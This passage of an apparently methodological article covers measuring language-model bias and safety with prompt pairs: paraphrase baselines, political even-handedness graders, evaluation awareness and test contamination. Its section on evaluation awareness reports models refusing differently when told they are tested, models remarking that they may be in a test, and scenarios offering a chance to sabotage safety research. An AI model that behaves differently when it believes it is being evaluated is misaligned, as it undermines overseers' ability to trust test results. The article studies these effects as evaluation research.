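Even an effect above the chance floor may not come from the intended feature. Changing "he" to "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording, and models are sensitive to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every such edit is a compound treatment, because nobody can change a feature of a text without choosing particular words. The effect of gender then has no single value, since stating the gender outright and changing only the pronouns could have different effects.

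One study compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a medical test, after removing the questions in which gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one sentence changed them on 14.1%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.27). A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answers on 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the paraphrases. That gap was small but significant (p = 0.038), so wording doesn't fully account for the effect of gender in every model.

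A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much text as the swap does. In a separate test with medical questions, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens each swap changes, then have a language model paraphrase the original, with up to 50 attempts, until the share matches to within half a percentage point. In one patient's message, the swap changed a single token, and the paraphrase changed a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one.

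Each item now has three versions: the original, the swap and the paraphrase. The test against the baseline is itself a paired comparison:

1. Measure how far the swap moves the model's answer probabilities from those for the original.
2. Measure how far the paraphrase moves them.
3. Subtract the second distance from the first on each item, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero.

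One of the distances they use is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% changes this distance but not the flip rate, because "yes" is still the more likely answer. To compare flip rates, they draw 1,000 new samples of items from the original set, keeping the versions of each item together, and count how often the swap produces no more flips than the paraphrase.

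Yang and colleagues used this method to re-analyse MedPerturb, which had reported that medical advice from language models depends on patients' gender and writing style. They gave two Llama models 100 patient descriptions and asked three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They edited the descriptions in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases or adding colourful language. The two models, three questions, four edits and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

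Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect in either model.

The method can also detect bias. Two Qwen models had to identify the profession of each person in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Yang and colleagues subtracted the log-odds of "professor" for the paraphrased biography from the log-odds for the gender-swapped one, and kept track of the direction of each swap. Changing the person from male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

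On most of the biographies, the models were so confident that a shift of 0.5 didn't change their answers. For the larger model, the gender swap produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than the paraphrase. An evaluator who looked only at flips would have concluded that this model was practically unbiased.

Yang and colleagues also checked the method on questions with an obvious answer. When they swapped the patient's gender, the smaller Llama model changed its answer about whether the patient was male in 87% of cases, and the test easily detected this. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answer, as expected.

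### Choosing a fair baseline

To find out whether an edit changed the responses at all, an evaluator can use repeated answers to the original prompt as the baseline. To attribute the change to the meaning of the edit, the evaluator also needs responses to a paraphrase. In the MedPerturb data, responses to the edited prompt differed from repeated answers to the original in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 they were not detectably different from responses to paraphrases. Yang and colleagues point out that part of the drop from 14 to 2 may reflect differences between the two tests.

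Paraphrases can be too strong a baseline when they change the meaning. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to a "fairly" intense ache than to a "somewhat" intense one, and every such difference raises the baseline that the effect of gender has to exceed. Paraphrases can also be too weak a baseline, because long edits are hard to match. Of the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 got a matching paraphrase and the rest got one that changed too little, which could slightly exaggerate the effect of colourful language. The gender swaps and removals didn't have this problem, since 196 of their 200 paraphrases matched.

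A closer control for a name is another name from the same gender and racial group. Young and Matthews replaced some patients' names this way, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This changed Gemini's rating in 18.5% of pairs, compared with 19.2% when they changed only the gender words. DeepSeek's rates were also similar, at 9.9% and 11.0%. But when changing the gender words altered DeepSeek's rating, it put women at a disadvantage 1.57 times as often as men, while the rating changes after a name swap had no consistent direction.

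For sycophancy, a common baseline is the same conversation without the user's remark. The measured effect then includes the effect of being challenged at all, which can be large. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking whether the model was sure changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without any content flipped Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 38.6% of the questions it could demonstrably answer correctly, about as many as stated wrong opinions did (32.8%). The same kind of pushback flipped only 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

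Reversing the opinion instead of removing it avoids part of this problem, because both versions then contain a user opinion of similar length and confidence. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate one feature, since only one of the opinions contradicts the model.

A statistical baseline can't correct for a badly made pair, so someone should also check the pairs themselves. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had two people review each pair independently and kept it only if both agreed on which combination of picture and text was unsafe. The team also made 60 pairs of photographs that were supposed to differ only in one marked region, but in 46 of them the image-editing software had changed something outside that region.

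### What a non-significant result leaves open

With 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues could detect only large differences in flip rates. Suppose the swap and the paraphrase each flip 10% of answers, independently of each other. Exactly one of them then flips the answer on 18% of items, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points. The swap's flip rate would have to be about 11 points higher than the paraphrase's to pass the corrected threshold. Colourful language passed it on one question, with a difference of 17 points. The more sensitive measures, based on probabilities, also showed no gender effect, so a large effect is unlikely in these two models, though a small one remains possible.

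The tests of distance also ignore direction. Suppose paraphrases raise the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1 in half of the cases and lower them by 1 in the other half, while changing the applicant's race raises them by 1 in every case. The average signed change is 0 for paraphrases and 1 for race, but the average size of the change is 1 for both, so a test that compares only sizes does not detect the difference.

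In another re-analysis, Yang and colleagues used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Describing a person as black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes produced significantly larger shifts than a matched paraphrase. But these tests compared only the size of the shifts, not their direction, so they can't rule out a consistent advantage for one group. A signed comparison with the paraphrases would be more informative.

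A model can also be unfit for use even if swapping gender changes its diagnoses no more often than rewording does. Patients have reason to worry if rewording one sentence changes 14% of diagnoses. Yang and colleagues interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from the baseline, which doesn't necessarily mean the swap had no effect. Huang and Zhang call an effect "unresolved" when its confidence interval includes zero. Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test like the one in *SafeStart*.

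### Comparing two systems on prompt pairs

Suppose an evaluator gives systems A and B the same 300 prompt pairs. A refuses 30% of the first versions and 20% of the second, while B refuses 25% and 22%. The feature changes A's refusal rate by 10 percentage points and B's by 3, a difference of 7 points between the two changes.

The calculation first compares the two prompts within each system, because systems differ in many other ways. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, treats the change within each model and item as its main result because an average across models could mix the effect of the changed feature with differences between the models.

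On each item, the evaluator subtracts A's score on the second version from its score on the first, does the same for B, and subtracts B's change from A's:

D = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)

With yes-or-no scores, D can take five values. It is 2 if A refused only the first version and B refused only the second. The table gives one set of counts that fits the refusal rates above.

| D | Number of items |
| --- | --- |
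| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 0 | 216 |
| −1 | 31 |
| −2 | 1 |

These values add up to 21, so their average is 21/300, or 0.07, which is the contrast of 7 points. The average of their squares is 0.31, and subtracting the square of 0.07 gives a variance of 0.305. The standard error is the square root of 0.305/300, or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 13.3 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the feature affects A more than B, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

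Comparing two systems directly uses two scores per item, while the contrast uses four. If each score contributes the same independent noise, the contrast has twice the variance and needs twice as many items to detect a gap of the same size. In practice the factor varies. If A's and B's refusals of the first versions had a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them would have a variance of about 0.20, and detecting a 7-point gap with 80% probability would take about 320 prompts, or 640 answers. Detecting a 7-point contrast with the same probability takes about 490 pairs, or 1,960 answers.

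Contrasts also tend to be smaller than the effects they compare. A's own change of 10 points has a variance of 0.21, so 165 pairs would be enough to detect it. The contrast needs about three times as many pairs, mainly because it is only 7 points.

Testing both systems on the same items helps less here than in a simple comparison, because subtracting within each system has already removed most of the variation in difficulty. The remaining benefit depends on how much the two systems tend to react to the feature on the same items. In this example, the correlation between A's change and B's change is only about 0.2. Using the same 300 pairs for both systems, rather than a separate 300 for each, reduces the standard error from 3.6 points to 3.2.

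Comparing the two systems requires testing the contrast between their changes, because testing each system separately can mislead. Suppose A's change were 6 points and B's 3 points, with standard errors of about 2.6 and 2.4. Only A's change would be significant, but the contrast would be 3 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the data would be compatible with equal effects.

The evaluator also has to choose the items without looking at how the systems respond to them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model responsible for refusals, keeps only harmful prompts that a safety-trained model refuses and the same model without safety training answers. This selection suits that purpose, but the resulting set can't be used to estimate how different the two models are, because it guarantees that their refusal rates differ by 100 points.

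A comparison of how much a feature affects two systems can depend on the scale. Suppose a feature lowers system A's refusal rate from 50% to 40% and system B's from 5% to 3%. A's change is five times as large in percentage points, but smaller in log-odds, at 0.41 compared with 0.53 for B. Percentage points are better for measuring how many users are affected. Log-odds may be better for judging how strongly each system responds to the feature, since a rate of 5% has little room to fall. If the two scales rank the systems differently, evaluators should report that.

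How an evaluator classifies the items can matter as much. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared how two language models represent related words in 81 languages. It calculated a contrast between two areas of meaning within each model, then the difference between the two models' contrasts. It computed intervals by resampling pairs of languages, keeping both models' results together. The difference was 0.0044 with one way of sorting the words into areas, with an interval entirely above zero, but −0.0029 with another, with an interval that included zero.

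Comparing systems' flip rates is riskier than comparing their signed differences, because a system whose answers vary more will flip more often whatever the feature. Young and Matthews tested whether their models' flip rates differed, but Nemotron's higher flip rate could come largely from its inconsistency. The evaluator should first subtract each system's baseline flip rate, measured with repeated or paraphrased prompts.

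Even then, a contrast applies only to the wording that the evaluator tested. Huang and Zhang compared ten models and found that their ranking under stated opinions was practically unrelated to their ranking under challenges that stated no opinion. GPT-5 mini was more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5 when given a fairly confident opposing opinion, which raised their flip rates by 38.1 and 13.1 points respectively. It was less sycophantic under a mild challenge, which raised the rates by 4.7 and 21.7 points.

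The choice of items has a similar effect. When given an opposing opinion, models changed their verdicts about 40 points more often on moral questions they had answered inconsistently across repeats than on those they had always answered the same way. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion's effect was 91.7 points on its ten most uncertain questions and 25.5 points on the whole set of 240. A system could therefore seem more sycophantic than another because the set contains more questions that it answers inconsistently. Reporting the contrast separately for questions that both systems answer consistently would help reveal this.

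## Political viewpoints and signs of being tested: prompt pairs in use

Developers use prompt pairs to check whether a model serves political opponents equally well. Researchers use them to check whether a model behaves differently when told in the prompt that it is being tested. In both cases a judge has to score free text, and the choice of judge can change the result.

### Requests from opposing political sides

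Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents a test called Paired Prompts. The two prompts in a pair are requests for the same kind of help on the same disputed topic, but from opposing viewpoints, for example on the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. The test's 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task. Some prompts are requests for a persuasive essay, and others for a funny story, an assessment of the evidence or the model's own opinion.

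An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced three scores. A pair counts as even-handed if the model engages helpfully with both requests, in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A pair would fail if the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The opposing-perspectives score is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, for instance through caveats or counterarguments. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines.

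| System | Even-handedness | System prompt | Reasoning before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | none | lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | its own | on |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | its own | off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | its own | off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | none | low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | its own | – |

Claude's system prompt told it to treat political viewpoints evenly, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic lists the unequal settings as a limitation and reports that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. The table therefore compares six systems rather than six models, and GPT-5 might not score the same 89% in ChatGPT.

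The top four systems are within 3 points of each other. Whether a 3-point gap is significant depends on how strongly results on the same topic are correlated, because there are nine pairs per topic. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the standard error of the gap between Gemini and Sonnet would be about 0.8 points, even without any reduction from giving both systems the same pairs, and a 3-point gap would be clearly significant. A correlation of about 0.34 within topics would make it borderline. Anthropic treats the four systems as similarly even-handed and warns that scores may vary between runs by somewhat more than its confidence intervals indicate.

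The test also covers mainly US politics, gives every topic equal weight however much the public cares about it, and includes only one response to one short prompt. It wouldn't detect a model that starts out even-handed but drifts towards the user's side over a long conversation.

### One score for two answers

The Paired Prompts grader reads both answers together and gives the pair a single even-handedness score, instead of scoring each answer separately. This is sensible for essays, because it is easier to see that one essay is more thorough than another than to rate either of them on an absolute scale. (As with any judge that compares two answers, position bias is a risk.)

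However, a joint score doesn't show the direction of any bias. A model that favours the left in 34% of pairs and never favours the right would score 66%, as would a model that favours each side in 17% of pairs, although only the first has a consistent political bias. The score is closer to a flip rate than to a signed difference, so Llama 4's result doesn't show which side it served better, if either.

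The other two scores apply to single responses, so an evaluator could calculate a signed difference between left-leaning and right-leaning requests, but Anthropic's post gives only overall rates. For example, Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests, which could mean 5% on each side, or 10% on one side and none on the other.

One-sided refusals can strongly affect this kind of test. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models analyse legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, and includes control pairs as a baseline. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between the main pairs and the controls. They rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made both Qwen models look much more even-handed. An evaluator should report results with and without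 those pairs, because having a request rejected is worse for a user than getting a slightly weaker essay.

The three scores can also rank systems differently. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet and corrected it 11 days later.) Grok and Llama differ by 3 points on this measure but by 30 on even-handedness. A model can write two equally persuasive essays without caveats, or may add a caveat to every essay and still argue one side much better.

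Any joint score also depends on how many features have to match. Anthropic points out that hardly any pair would pass if words such as "although" had to appear in the same place in both answers, while a test that compared only length would miss cases where one answer was worded more persuasively. A score of 95% therefore can't be interpreted without the grader's instructions.

### How much depends on the grader

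Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors', so Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the pairs to check whether this affected the results. On even-handedness, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other on 85%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because most pairs pass. Two graders who each call 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. At those pass rates, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate. Models may also agree with each other more than people do because they miss the same things.

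Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that different graders gave the systems. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between Sonnet and Opus, but 0.86 between Sonnet and GPT-5. Because there were so few systems and one scored far below the rest, that system can largely determine these correlations.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two companies' graders differed most on Llama 4. In a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex. In others, both answers were helpful but one was better argued. Claude's stricter grading seems closer to the written definition of even-handedness, but Llama 4's score, the most striking in the results, is also the one that depends most on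 the grader.

Graders may have political leanings too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three judges: the most right-leaning and most left-leaning of the models it had tested, and a relatively centrist one. The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but they did not place deliberately balanced control responses exactly in the centre, and these scores leaned left overall. Averaging scores removes errors that differ between judges, but not a lean they share.

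The problem gets worse when developers train on the output of a model related to the grader. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test models trained on answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. The paper warns that some of the measured improvement may reflect Haiku's preference for the style of a related model, and treats its results only as an indication of direction.

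### Whether equal treatment is the right standard

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that, in some studies, models that concentrated on factual accuracy appeared biased when the facts favoured one side. This is a serious problem for pairs that ask the model to evaluate the evidence for a claim. If the evidence for one claim is much stronger, an accurate model should give unequal answers, and a grader that looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides would penalise it. The problem is less serious for persuasive essays, where each user has asked for the best case for one side.

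*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead measures neutrality by people's approval of the responses. The two definitions can give different results, because two essays of equal length and depth might please only one side if the model describes the other side's views in terms that side's supporters would reject. A weakness of using approval is that people may dislike an answer because it is correct.

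Some of the criticism concerns Anthropic's motives. President Trump had issued an executive order against "woke AI" that required companies selling chatbots to the government to keep them free of political bias. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Claude's training as an adjustment to current US political demands, and cites a training instruction about respecting traditional values. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office, but that it revises them regularly. Either way, the pairs and grading instructions are public, so critics can change the definition and rerun the test.

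### The same request as a test and as real use

A safety test is useful only if models behave in it roughly as they do in ordinary use. Models that recognise a test might act more cautiously, so researchers have begun to give models the same request with different statements about its purpose. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) placed a statement before each request that described it as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. The rest of the introductory text stayed the same. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 requests and collected seven answers to every version, one at temperature zero and six at higher temperatures, for a total of 840 answers per model (20 × 2 × 3 × 7).

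The third, neutral framing is essential. The next table shows the changes in refusal rates, in percentage points. For all models except OLMo-3-Instruct, the first column comes from adding the other two.

| Model | Test minus neutral | Live use minus neutral | Test minus live use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-Instruct (7B) | +11.8 | +7.5 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | −3.6 | +11.4 | −15.0 |
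| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −3.2 | +5.7 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | +24.6 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.2 | +3.9 | −7.1 |

OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time under the test framing and 47.5% under the neutral one, a significant difference (p = 0.007). The other four models refused less often under the test framing than under the live-use framing. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was large because mentioning a live user made it refuse much more often. It refused slightly more often under the test framing than under the neutral one. Without the neutral framing, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that being tested makes Llama 3.1 8B refuse less often.

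Mentioning a live user also raised OLMo's refusal rate, by 7.5 points, and its rates under the test and live-use framings did not differ significantly (p = 0.141). Much of the 11.8-point rise could therefore be a reaction to any remark about where the request came from.

OLMo also gave fewer harmful answers in the test than in live use, 3.6% compared with 7.1% (p = 0.024). Only six of the 20 requests contributed to this difference, all in the same direction, which is the fewest that can reach significance in an exact test. A single request accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful answers across the three framings, so this result has little evidence behind it.

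Burnat and Davidson also tested the base version of OLMo 3, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base model refused 10.7 points less often under the test framing than under the live-use framing, whereas the finished model tended to refuse more often under the test framing. They infer that the later training reversed the pattern. The effect of the test framing, relative to neutral, differed between the two models. The evidence for this difference was borderline for refusals (p = 0.050) and stronger for harmful answers (p = 0.025), though a resampling check raised the second p-value to 0.18.

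They describe the experiment as a pilot and use it to plan a larger one with 480 requests. They estimate that they would need a sample of 884 to detect a 4.3-point difference in OLMo's refusals between test and live use with 80% probability. (Their table calls this a number of trials, but their text compares it with the planned 480 items.) The planning formula for paired tests gives a similar number, about 870, from their observed disagreement rate of 20.7%. The difference between test and neutral is nearly three times as large, so detecting it would require a sample of only 103. They also leave the comparison with a paraphrase baseline for later, although they collected answers to both paraphrases.

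### When a second judge changes the result

A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled the pilot's answers without seeing the framing. When Burnat and Davidson had Llama Guard 3 label the same answers, OLMo still produced fewer harmful answers under the test framing than under the live-use framing, but by 2.5 points instead of 3.6. With Qwen's labels, the framing's effect on harmful answers differed significantly from OLMo's in three of the four other instruction-tuned models, but with Llama Guard's labels it did so only in Llama 3.1 8B.

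Qwen judged whether the model gave the harmful help, while Llama Guard judged whether the response contained unsafe material. Llama Guard sometimes flagged a refusal as unsafe because the refusal repeated the dangerous topic. For Llama 3.1 70B, the kappa between the two judges was −0.24, meaning they agreed less often than chance would predict.

About half of OLMo-3-Instruct's answers to the more harmful requests were empty. Qwen was instructed to count an empty answer as a refusal. Llama Guard labeled 45% of empty answers unsafe, apparently because of the request alone, until the researchers overrode those labels. Empty answers are harmless, but most people wouldn't take an increase in them to mean that a model had become more cautious.

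In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, in the original form and in four other framings. One framing stated that the situation was real, and another that a grader would assess the response. Of the 140 comparisons with the original form, 21 were significant by McNemar's test, after correction for multiple tests, when a language model judged the responses, and one was significant when a keyword rule was used.

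| Framing | Average compliance, model judge | Average compliance, keyword rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Real situation | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Graded response | 13.2% | 17.4% |

The two scoring methods gave almost the same average for the original requests but differed by 4 to 5 points for the other two framings, so grading errors did not cancel within these pairs. A keyword rule looks for set phrases, so it can miss a reply that avoids the request using different wording. Models may give such replies more often when the prompt mentions a real situation or a grader. Comparing the two methods only on the original requests would have missed this problem, so any check of a judge against human labels should include both versions of the prompt.

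Fewer refusals also don't always mean more compliance. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave one DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real and as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%. Nearly all of the difference went to answers that the scoring rule classed as ambiguous. Reporting only refusals would suggest a loss of safety that doesn't appear in the compliance rate.

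Results can also hold when the judge changes. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. A note announcing a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points on average. The main judge never saw the note, and a second judge reproduced the effect on a sample of 7,200 answers. The kappa between the judges was 0.88, probably in part because both sorted answers into the same categories of refusal and compliance.

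Even so, an average can hide a weak result in one language. A native speaker's check of the main judge gave a kappa of 0.85 or more in four of the Indian languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements.

### Prompts that merely look like tests

Some researchers look for evaluation awareness inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. A successful probe is often taken as evidence that the model represents this distinction. But the probe may be detecting the prompt's format, because test prompts usually look different from users' messages, with numbered options and fixed layouts.

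In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two. She trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chat messages of similar length. She then added users' messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a set of test dialogues, which look like casual chat. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format alone no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. The table shows how often each probe labelled the prompts as tests.

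| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe with paired training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe got both mixed cases almost entirely wrong, so it had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, which suggests the layout rather than the style caused the errors.

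The result of paired training is harder to interpret. It shows that the model's activations contain enough information to separate the four kinds of prompt. But the probe was trained on examples from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise those sources instead of the purpose of a prompt. The study also covers only one model and one simple type of probe.

When models themselves judge whether a prompt is a test, they also seem to rely on format. Nayan and colleagues measured how well models make this judgment using the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random prompt from ordinary use (0.5 is chance). The best of their 37 models scored 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, but the best score on Devbunova's prompts was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

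The effects that Garg and colleagues and Burnat and Davidson found are harder to explain by format, because the request had the same format in every framing. Neither of Devbunova's probes labelled any of 920 prompts from safety tests as a test. Most of those prompts are plain requests that look much like something a malicious user might type.

Some framing studies change the format along with the stated purpose. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, compared test-like and realistic prompts on GPT-OSS-20B. The test-like prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the realistic ones asked only for the answer. The model reasoned at greater length and gave fewer bare answers under the test-like prompts, but it may just have been following instructions. A fair comparison would ask for the same kind of answer in both prompts.

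### Awareness of a test, or a response to words

A difference between the framings shows that the model's behaviour changed with the framing. Burnat and Davidson claim only this, and nothing about deception or hidden goals. Calling the change awareness of being tested assumes that the model treated the framing as information about whether the request was a test, and acted differently for that reason.

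Garg and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this interpretation because they varied the strength of the signal. Compared with no note, a note that responses were logged to improve the product raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points. A note that an AI safety team would review the logged responses raised them by 7.1 points, and an openly announced safety test raised them by 13.8. The effects of the two logging notes differ by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7), although neither note contains the word "test" or "evaluation". The safety-team note raised refusals more than the product note in all 24 combinations of model and language.

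The announced test also raised refusals of harmless requests, but only by 3.9 points, so the models didn't just become more reluctant to answer in general. They were less selective in the Indian languages, where these refusals rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.1 in English.

However, mentioning a safety-team review suggests not only that someone is watching, but also that the request may be dangerous and that the reader wants a careful answer. A model could refuse more often for that reason without distinguishing a test from real use. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge the same weakness in their own framing, which mentions a "safety" evaluation. A note about a test of helpfulness or writing style would help separate the two explanations. If refusals rose only when the note mentioned safety, awareness of being tested would be an unlikely cause.

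The results of Nayan and colleagues also count against the simple explanation that models behave well because they think they are being tested. Telling models that the situation was real reduced compliance by 5.8 points, slightly more than the 4.8-point reduction from telling them that a grader would assess the response. The "deployment" condition of Garg and colleagues contained no note, so their 13.8 points measure the effect of announcing a test compared with saying nothing. The effect could be much smaller compared with an explicit statement of real use.

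Models that were better at telling test transcripts from real ones were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (correlation −0.79). If recognising a test caused the change, one might expect the opposite. The correlation doesn't settle the question, because a model doesn't need to be good at recognising tests when the prompt announces one.

Nayan and colleagues also shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and comparable random shifts did not reproduce the effect, so the model's behaviour evidently depends on something that lies along this direction. Shifting the activations towards "test" made the model comply more often, so if the direction represents test awareness, that awareness makes this model less safe in tests. Burnat and Davidson's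 results for the same model are consistent with the increase in compliance.

Some models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in simulated AI companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. These remarks are more direct evidence of awareness than a change in refusals, but they don't show that the suspicion changed the models' behaviour. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that such remarks have only a limited effect on behaviour.

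That effect is hard to isolate by comparing answers with and without the remark. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cut such remarks out of a model's reasoning and let it continue. For one type of remark, the model refused 44.9% of requests with the remark left in and 32.9% with it removed, but the second figure counts only continuations that didn't mention a test again. When the model did mention one again, it refused 54.0% of the time. Excluding those continuations removes some of the answers most likely to be refusals from only one side of the comparison, so the 12-point gap probably isn't a fair estimate of the remark's effect.

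Models are rarely told that they are being tested, so it is more useful to know which features of a test reveal it. Souly and colleagues distinguish the task from the environment, such as the simulated user and tool outputs. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulation, the best model could tell the results from real usage only 62% of the time. Scenarios with a chance to sabotage safety research were easier to recognise as tests. A task that arouses suspicion in a test may also do so in real use, and if it does, the test is still a fair guide to behaviour. An unrealistic environment is a bigger problem because it exists only in the test.

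An evaluator can examine how the environment affects a model by running the same task in a crude simulation and a realistic one, and comparing the model's actions item by item. Burnat and Davidson recommend randomly varying the wording of prompts that state their purpose, and replacing it regularly. Otherwise a developer could train a model to behave the same under the published framings while it still behaves differently under others.

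## Items that a system has already seen

Suppose B's developer found 60 of the evaluator's 300 harmful prompts in a public collection and used them in B's safety training, while A's developer did not. Both systems still receive identical prompts, but B has already been trained on a fifth of them. Pairing removes differences between items, but it does not correct for contamination (prior exposure to the items), which can differ between systems.

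### How items reach a system

The simplest way for a system to see test items in advance is through publication, because developers train language models on text from the web, and many items are posted on sites such as Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI audited it and declared that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI and The Decoder reported that the audit found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix from training may pass such a test even though the test rejects other correct fixes.

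Developers also deliberately train on test prompts. A public list of harmful requests is convenient for teaching a model to refuse, and a developer may see nothing wrong with using it.

Test transcripts can also end up in training data, because researchers quote their prompts and the models' answers in papers and blog posts that later models may learn from. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, avoided this problem by experimenting on models that had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before Anthropic published the test they were studying. Models trained since then may have seen material from the test.

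Finally, a system with web access can find the items during the test, even if they are newer than all of its training data.

### Knowing the prompt or having learned the behaviour

In mathematics, it's fairly easy to tell memory from ability. A model that has memorised the answer to one problem will often fail when the numbers change, and the memory is useless outside the test. The distinction is harder to draw in safety, because a model that refuses a request after being trained to refuse exactly that request has behaved correctly, and would also refuse a real user who typed the same words.

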